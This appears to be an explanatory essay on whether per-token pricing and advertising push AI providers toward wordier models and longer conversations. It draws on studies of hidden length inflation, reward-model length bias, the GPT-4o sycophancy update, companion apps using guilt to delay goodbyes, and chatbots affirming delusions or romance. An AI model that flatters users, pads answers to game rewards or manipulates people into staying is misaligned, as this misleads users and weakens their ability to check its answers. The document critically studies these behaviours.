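In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe five ways a provider could secretly make a model write more while still counting the tokens honestly. The simplest adds a hidden instruction to explain more. Others add text to the user's question or retrain the model. The researchers tested all five on four open-weight models, using 500 multiple-choice science questions.

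Every method made answers more than ten times as long on average, and accuracy fell by only 1.9 percentage points on average. With the hidden instruction, accuracy rose slightly, and a model acting as judge rated 97% of the answers natural. The most aggressive method made one model's answers 720 times as long, but only a quarter of the answers it produced across the four models seemed natural.

These ratios exaggerate the effect on everyday use. The researchers capped answers at 4,096 tokens, so a 720-fold increase means that the normal answers averaged fewer than six tokens. Most providers would draw complaints if they made a two-page answer ten times as long. But the experiment supports the claim that providers can influence length, and it shows that checking accuracy alone would not reveal that they had.

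How well buyers can judge the length an answer needed depends on the task. Anyone can see that a question about the largest planet needs one word. Judging whether a 2,000-line change could have been 800 lines is much harder, and a buyer who cannot see the model's reasoning has almost no way to judge its length.

Chen and colleagues also developed a test for hidden lengthening. A buyer asks the same question twice, once normally and once with a request for a longer answer. If the provider is already making the model write at length, the request should add less length than usual. In controlled tests, the method falsely flagged fewer than 2% of honest services on average.

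The test flagged 7 of 15 third-party services that offered OpenAI models. The researchers warn that this does not prove intent. Six of the seven also scored exactly the minimum needed for a flag. The test flagged seven of the eleven services offering newer models and none of the four offering the older GPT-4o mini. The newer models may respond less to requests for length even when no reseller interferes. Running the same test on OpenAI's own service would help separate the effect of the model from that of the reseller.

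### When long answers cost the provider money

Revenue rises with tokens for only some customers. TSE's *How should AI be priced?* (2026), an interview with the economist Alex Smolin, explains that consumers often pay a monthly fee for a limited amount of use, while developers pay a fixed price per token. Suppose tokens cost a provider $5 per million to generate, and a subscriber pays $20 and asks 1,000 questions in a month. Making each answer 400 tokens longer costs the provider $2, a tenth of the fee. If a developer asks the same questions at $15 per million tokens, the longer answers bring in another $6, leaving the provider $4 after the cost of generating them.

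Long answers can still bring in money from subscribers who reach their limit sooner and buy a larger plan. The distinction between subscribers and customers who pay by the token is also becoming less clear. On 1 June 2026, the coding assistant GitHub Copilot switched from counting requests to counting tokens, including those the model reads, which GitHub (2026) describes as a step toward a sustainable business. GitHub used to bear the cost when a request took more tokens than usual, but now a customer who has used up the monthly allotment pays for the extra tokens.

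Even when customers pay by the token, profit may not rise with length. To produce each new token, a model has to read its stored record of all the earlier ones, so the time per token grows. Feng, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *SnowballCost*, describe the time for an answer of L tokens as

T = cL + dL²,

where c and d depend on the model and the hardware. Revenue grows only in proportion to L, so a long enough answer loses money. With one widely used serving program, a million-token answer took 1.8 times as long as the rate at 131,000 tokens would predict. This matters little for ordinary chat, where 99% of answers have fewer than about 5,000 tokens and the time is nearly proportional to length.

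Scarce computing capacity also weakens the incentive to lengthen answers. A provider that can already sell every token its machines produce earns nothing extra and serves fewer people when it makes one customer's answer longer, because other customers would have paid the same price for that capacity.

Competition can lower or raise the number of tokens billed. Customers may leave a model that wastes their time or runs up large bills. But Artola Velasco and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider can attract customers with a low price per token and make up the difference by reporting more tokens. A provider that charges 20% less per token and bills for 25% more tokens earns the same per answer. Longer answers would have the same effect if customers compared only the price per token.

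One provider has openly tried to make its model write less. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic told the model in its coding agent to write at most 25 words between actions and at most 100 in final responses, unless the task needed more. Anthropic wanted to curb the well-known wordiness of Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm (InfoQ, 2026), but broader tests later showed a 3% drop in quality. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

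The episode counts against the idea that providers always want longer output. It also suggests that some text that looks wasteful is useful to the model, perhaps because writing down what it has found helps it decide what to do next. But it does not show how Anthropic weighed revenue, computing costs and users' complaints, because the costs and the complaints would both favour shorter answers.

### Training that rewards length

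Models might write at length even if nobody charged for tokens, because developers often train them on human ratings. People compare pairs of answers, and a second program, called a reward model, learns to predict which one people will prefer. The developer then trains the language model to get high scores from the reward model. If longer answers tend to score higher, the language model learns to write more, just as training on users' approval can teach it to flatter them.

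Researchers found this bias toward length soon after training on human feedback became common. In 2023, Shen and colleagues showed that reward models could learn to give longer answers higher scores even when the extra text did not help. Singhal and colleagues found that improvements in reward came largely from longer responses. In 2024, Chiang and Lee tested models on questions whose answers were already in the prompt. Models trained on human feedback still wrote out unnecessary calculations. Models acting as judges also favored longer answers, and GPT-4 often preferred a long wrong answer to a short correct one. Evaluators have since developed scores that correct for length.

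Training in which a program checks whether the answer is right can also make answers longer. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites a finding by Liu and colleagues that GRPO, a common method of this kind, artificially lengthened responses, especially wrong ones. GRPO's original formula averages the penalty for a wrong answer over its tokens, so each token is penalized less in a long wrong answer than in a short one.

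Most of these findings concern older models, and developers may have corrected for them. But the findings show that a developer could produce a wordy model just by trying to make one that people rate highly, without wanting to increase anyone's bill.

### How wordy models are now

Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, measured how much unnecessary text 76 models produce. They wrote 304 prompts that need only a very short reply, such as simple factual questions, requests for a one-line command and messages too vague to answer. For each prompt they also wrote the shortest sufficient reply, such as "Jupiter" for the largest planet, and counted how many more characters each model used.

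GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, was the oldest of the well-known models and did best, typically writing about 23 characters too many. GPT-5.2 typically wrote about 87 too many. The excess varied by more than a factor of ten across the 76 models. Among the 57 models with known release dates, it rose slightly with release date. The correlation was only 0.21, and with so few models, one at least that strong would arise by chance about 12% of the time, so the trend is uncertain.

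An excess of 87 characters is about 15 words, or four seconds of reading. That is trivial for one person, but it adds up over billions of answers. The test leaves out long reports and explanations, where unnecessary text would waste the most of readers' time, because the shortest sufficient report is hard to define. It covers models available at the end of 2025, so current ones may be more or less wordy.

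All 76 models had a price per token, yet some wrote far more than others. Token billing therefore cannot explain the differences in length, although it could still make all the models somewhat wordier.

For code, measurements disagree even on whether models write more than people.

| Source | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Yang and colleagues | Agents' successful fixes and the original human fixes | Agents' fixes are longer |
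| *SWE-CI* | Models' and people's solutions to tasks in maintaining software | Models change fewer lines |
| *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* | Human and model-written code in several languages | Models write about half as many lines |

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, looked only at fixes that passed their tests, and left out new files, tests and documentation. For every model, more than 15% of these fixes were over one and a half times as long as the human version, and newer models tended to write longer fixes. Two models used to classify the reasons attributed the extra length to wordy code in around 60% of the longer fixes, changes beyond the request in 50–65% and unnecessary error handling in 20–30%. Changes beyond the request are probably the worst for reviewers, who have to work out why each one is there.

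*SWE-CI* (2026) found the opposite on tasks that models solved. The human solutions were longer but easier to maintain, and the extra lines often divided the code into clearer parts. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) found that human-written code was also more complex and had more branches. These results may all be correct, because writing a short fix for an existing program is a different task from writing a complete function. Shorter code is not always quicker to review, since a reviewer may understand 60 well-organised lines faster than 40 dense ones.

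Length also depends on the product. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that the median pull request from Claude Code changed 495 lines, which would take 1 hour and 39 minutes to read at 300 lines an hour. In a typical Claude Code pull request, comments made up about 8% of the added code, while typical pull requests from OpenAI's Codex and from people added no comments. Comments can help a reviewer, but *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) found that redundant comments and excessive complexity were among the most common problems in hard-to-read model code, while hard-to-read human code more often lacked explanation.

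Agents may also add more unnecessary code as a project grows. *Beyond Passing Tests* describes a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extended their own programs, and the code became wordier in most cases. Instructions to write good code improved the first version, but the code then deteriorated as quickly as it did without them.

### Whether pricing makes answers longer

No study seems to have isolated the effect of pricing on the length of answers. There is good evidence that providers can lengthen answers and that buyers often cannot tell, but much weaker evidence that large developers do so to raise their revenue. There is better evidence that training makes answers long, and a developer with many subscribers has a reason to want shorter ones. Small resellers have less reputation to lose and may have more to gain, but the audit by Chen and colleagues is too uncertain to show that they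 inflate answers.

Pricing could still matter even if no one deliberately pads answers. A developer that finds its model is too wordy has to spend money to fix it and may lose some quality, as Anthropic did. If most of its customers pay by the token, the fix also reduces revenue, so the developer may give it a lower priority.

Researchers could test part of the argument by sending the same questions to the same model through a subscription and through a service that charges by the token. Longer answers from the metered service would be evidence that pricing affects length, if the two services otherwise gave the model the same instructions. But the comparison would not detect an effect of pricing on training if the developer had trained one model for both kinds of customer, because both sets of answers would be longer.

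Another test would be to compare the length of Copilot's output before and after GitHub changed its billing on 1 June. Researchers would have to compare the same models on similar tasks, because new models arrived over the same months. GitHub offers models that other companies trained, so the comparison would mostly measure changes in GitHub's own instructions and settings.

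## Engagement and answers that prolong the conversation

Engagement is a business measure of how long, how often and how intensely people use a product. A chatbot can increase it without writing long answers. Suppose someone asks how to return a pair of shoes. One 500-word answer could cover the deadline, the label and the refund, and the person would then close the chat. Five 60-word answers, each ending with an offer to explain the next step, contain fewer words but take five exchanges. A provider that charges for each token of output earns more from the long answer, while one that shows an advertisement under every answer earns more from the five short ones.

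### When use earns money and when it costs money

Advertising ties revenue to use most directly. ChatGPT's first advertisements cost $60 per thousand views, or 6 cents each, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT ads finally leave the US*. A 400-token answer costs 0.2 cents to generate at the $5 per million tokens assumed earlier, so one view pays for 30 answers. Prolonging a free user's conversation is then profitable if more than one in 30 of the extra answers carries an advertisement. The share would have to be somewhat higher in practice, because the model also processes the earlier conversation each time it answers.

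A chatbot provider has less incentive to prolong sessions when advertisers pay by the click. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by August 2026 most campaigns on ChatGPT paid by the click or used bidding aimed at outcomes such as sales. An hour of chat about a film earns little this way because few people will click on an ad. The provider earns more if people habitually ask the chatbot before they buy something, even if each conversation is short.

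Subscribers pay a flat fee, so extra questions cost the provider money, just as longer answers do. But a subscriber who has not opened the app for weeks may cancel, so the most profitable subscriber uses the product just enough to renew. Metered customers, by contrast, usually bring in more money the more they use.

Free users who see no advertisements cost the provider money and bring in none, unless they later subscribe. ChatGPT's free users can turn off advertisements in exchange for fewer free messages a day, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*.

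### Advertising in the main chatbots

ChatGPT began showing ads to adults in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The ads appear only on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month in the United States. The system that chooses them uses a language model to interpret what a user wants over several messages (Osmundson, 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*), so a longer conversation gives it more information.

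Google shows ads in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. In October it extended them to 10 more countries and, in the United States, to follow-up questions (Sood, 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). Google's separate Gemini app seems likely to get them too. *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) reports that the company is hiring a director to build advertising into the app. Anthropic has ruled out ads in Claude.

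In August, ChatGPT's advertising revenue was still small, at a rate of $1 billion a year, or less than $1 for each of its more than one billion weekly users. A Go subscriber pays $96 a year, as much as advertising brought in from about a hundred average users. But many users lived in countries without advertisements, and the annual rate of advertising revenue had grown tenfold since late March.

When OpenAI announced its first advertising tests, it said it would keep ads away from topics such as health, mental health and politics. If it still keeps them away, a long conversation with a distressed person costs the company money and earns none directly, though it may make that person more likely to come back.

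### Four patterns and their innocent explanations

Critics of chatbots blame engagement incentives for several habits, each of which could also help the user.

| Pattern | Innocent explanation | Evidence that would help separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Closing question or offer | More information would improve the answer | Whether it also follows complete answers to clear requests |
| Praise | The work is good, or a learner needs encouragement | Whether the same work gets less praise when the user says a stranger wrote it |
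| Agreement | The user is right | Whether both people in a dispute get agreement when each describes the same facts |
| Reply that delays a goodbye | Politeness, or concern for someone in danger | Whether it also follows ordinary goodbyes |

These tests can show that a habit doesn't help the user, but not why the model has it. Training a model on users' approval might produce as much flattery as training it to prolong conversations.

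The main difficulty with closing questions is telling which ones are useful. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues, 2026) sorts the questions in four public collections of conversations by type. It counts "What do you mean by X?" as clarification and "Would you like me to continue?" as engagement maintenance. Only 17–28% of the questions were what it calls curiosity-oriented, meaning that they ask users to think about reasons, assumptions or alternatives. Engagement maintenance was one of the most common other types in WildChat, a large collection of real chats.

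The researchers then matched curiosity-oriented questions with other questions from the same family of models on similar topics. In the three collections of real chats, users' next messages were 3 to 11 words longer after a curiosity-oriented question, but users were not consistently more likely to ask another question. Such a question seems to get a fuller reply without necessarily prolonging the conversation. However, people with complicated problems may both prompt these questions and write longer replies, and many of the models are old.

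A provider could test whether closing offers of further help are useful by removing them from a random half of conversations. If people sent fewer messages in those conversations but finished just as many tasks, the offers had mostly been prolonging the chat.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of flattery is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this mixture of flattery and excessive agreement "sycophancy".

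OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

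An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.6 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If approval has weight *a* and quality has weight 1 − *a*, the two rewards are

honest: 0.9(1 − *a*) + 0.6*a* = 0.9 − 0.3*a*

flattering: 0.7(1 − *a*) + 0.9*a* = 0.7 + 0.2*a*

The flattering answer wins once *a*, the weight of approval, exceeds 0.4. If three separate changes each add 0.15 to that weight, no single change is enough for flattery to win, but together they raise the weight to 0.45. A developer that tests each change separately would not foresee the problem.

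OpenAI's automated tests mostly looked good, but none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. The small share of users given the new model in a trial seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the favourable user data, and later called this the wrong decision. The experts' review was advisory and could not stop the release.

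By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight and let problems of behaviour or personality block a release even when the metrics are good. It also planned to add an optional early test phase and announce changes more fully.

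The case is good evidence that training on approval can produce flattery. It is weaker evidence about engagement, because a thumbs-up records whether someone liked an answer, not how long they stayed. But OpenAI also listed "usage patterns" among the measures it examined in user trials before a release, so a version could have looked better just because people used it more.

### How much models flatter

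Other developers' models also flatter users. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. Some of the human judgements came from strangers on an online forum who decide who is at fault in a dispute, and they may be harsher than a friend would be. The models tested are also more than a year old.

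Flattery can also result from training a model to be warm, even when the developer has good reasons for wanting warmth. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models to sound warmer and found that the models made more factual mistakes and more often confirmed users' false beliefs, especially when the user seemed sad.

Roine, Refsum and Rettberg (2026), in *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!*, argue that chatbots have learned to affirm whatever users say because developers pursue engagement. They compare this to improvised theatre, where actors accept and build on each other's ideas, except that a chatbot hardly ever resists. One of their examples is the journalist Kevin Roose's two-hour conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, in which it declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Its tone returned to normal when Roose asked for help buying a rake.

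Close reading can show that the chatbot kept affirming Roose, but not that a developer trained it to hold users' attention. Roose had asked about its feelings and told it he liked it, and a model that predicts likely text could have responded with affirmation without any training on engagement.

### Goodbyes and long relationships

The clearest evidence of resistance to ending a conversation comes from companion apps, which offer a simulated friend or partner. *Emotional manipulation by AI companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes in six popular apps. More than a third of the replies used tactics to delay the user, such as guilt or hints at something they would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies led to as many as 14 times more messages after the goodbye. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

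Participants who noticed the manipulation were also more inclined to stop using the app. Manipulation that prolongs a conversation can therefore lead users to cancel their subscriptions, which gives companies that depend on renewals some reason to avoid it. These findings may not apply to general chatbots such as ChatGPT or Gemini, whose users often want to finish a task and leave.

A chatbot can also keep people using it without trying to stop them from leaving. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 Americans who used general chatbots for emotional support, eight of whom also kept diaries for four weeks. Most had started with practical tasks and gradually moved to personal problems. They valued a listener who was always available and did not judge them, but some kept using the chatbots despite worrying about dependence and one-sided agreement.

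The researchers blame features that they say serve engagement, such as constant availability and weak prompts to stop. But their interviews also support a simpler explanation, that people may come back because the chatbot helps and they have nowhere better to go. One participant could not afford $200 for therapy, and others did not want to burden their friends. Interviews with people who already use chatbots every week cannot distinguish between these explanations.

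### Romantic messages and delusional spirals

Some long conversations end very badly. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the chats of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm that they or their families linked to chatbots. One died by suicide. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. A model labelled each message for 28 features, such as romantic interest or a claim that the chatbot was sentient. It agreed with the majority of human raters on 77.9% of a sample of 560 labels.

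More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some form of sycophancy. That figure includes messages that summarise what the user has just said, which a good listener also does. More strikingly, in 37.5% of the messages the chatbot told users that they or their ideas had great significance.

To measure engagement, the researchers counted how many messages followed each message in the same conversation. They compared messages with and without each feature, adjusting for how far into the conversation the message came. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Claims that the chatbot was sentient also predicted longer conversations.

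This does not show that romantic messages kept people talking. Someone who has fallen in love with a chatbot will probably write to it for hours whatever it replies. Romantic roleplay may also run longer than a recipe request. Long conversations give romance more time to develop, and the adjustment for position may not fully remove that effect. A few people with very long romantic conversations could heavily influence the result, because each of their messages counts separately.

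Everyone in the sample had reported harm, and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion. People who flirted with a chatbot and then lost interest would not appear, so the doubling may not hold for ordinary users. The study also cannot be used to estimate how common such spirals are. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlations and call for research on causes.

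They did find that when a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within its next three messages. This fits the idea that the user and the chatbot reinforce each other. Randomly assigning people to a chatbot that declares its love would be unethical, but a provider could give a random group of users a version that politely declines romance. If their conversations were shorter than other users', the romantic replies had probably been prolonging them.

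### Whether flattery makes users check less

Flattery matters for oversight because a chat user is usually the only reviewer of the answer they receive. A company can ask a colleague with no stake in a code change to review it, but a chat user judges an answer that may have just praised them. If flattery lowered users' detection rate from 60% to 40%, the share of mistakes they miss would rise from 40% to 60%. That is 50% more missed mistakes, even if the answers contained no more mistakes than before.

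Experiments show that flattery can increase trust. Cheng and colleagues had 1,604 people read or take part in conversations about personal conflicts. Those who received sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers higher, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Rathje and colleagues found in experiments on political questions that people considered an agreeable chatbot unbiased and one that challenged them highly biased, so they would have little reason to correct for flattery.

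But Carro's *Flattering to Deceive* (2024) found that agreeing with users reduced their trust. Participants answered factual questions with the help of either ordinary ChatGPT or a version designed to agree with them. Those with the agreeable version said they trusted it less and were less likely to keep using it.

The type of question may explain the difference. Someone who can look up the answer to a factual question may catch the chatbot agreeing with a mistake, but nobody can look up who was right in a quarrel, so agreement may seem like good judgement. If so, flattery does the most damage where users are least able to check an answer. This is a conjecture, because the studies differ in many other ways.

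Measuring users' trust is also not the same as measuring whether they check answers. To test checking directly, researchers would plant errors in a chatbot's answers, add praise to the answers that half the users see, and count how many errors each group caught. The test should cover work as well as personal advice. An engineer who asks a model to criticise a plan is using it as a reviewer, and would not get a useful second opinion if it flattered them instead.

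Training on user ratings can also make a model more flattering if people give more thumbs-ups to flattering answers. Users of that model then supply the next round of ratings, which can reinforce the effect. Automation bias could make this worse, since users would also give good ratings to answers with mistakes they had not noticed.

### What providers promise and what outsiders can check

OpenAI has repeatedly said that it does not try to maximise the time people spend in ChatGPT. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI says they are no longer optimizing ChatGPT to keep you chatting* reports that in August 2025 the company said it wanted people to use the product only when it helped. In its announcement of advertising, *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." It also said that advertisements do not influence answers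 and that it puts users' trust ahead of revenue.

Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* argues that such promises are hard to keep. Even advertisements kept separate from the answers give a company a reason to get people to stay longer and return more often, though the most useful conversation may be a short one. Anthropic expects this incentive to grow once revenue targets depend on advertising.

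Anthropic sells a rival product without advertisements, so the argument against advertisements suits its business. It also earns more when customers who pay by usage use Claude more, so going without advertisements removes only one of the incentives to prolong conversations. The policy could change, since Anthropic promises only to explain its reasons if it reconsiders.

Outsiders can see which plans carry advertisements and whether those are clearly labelled. They can also send thousands of test messages and count how often the replies end with an offer, give misplaced praise or delay a goodbye. They cannot see the reward signals, their weights or the measures developers use to decide whether to release a new version. OpenAI says that its measures of trust stayed strong as it expanded advertising, but its announcement gives no figures.

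A company could technically keep a promise not to optimise for time spent while training on approval or choosing versions that bring people back more often, and either could lengthen conversations. The promise would be much easier to test if the company published the measures it uses to approve releases.

Because ChatGPT's advertisements reached different countries in different months, researchers could also test this by asking volunteers for their chat histories and comparing how conversations changed in countries that had just received advertisements with how they changed in countries still waiting for them. Chen and Stratton used this method to study firms that adopted coding agents. The comparison could detect a change OpenAI made only where it shows advertisements, but not a change it made to the model everywhere.
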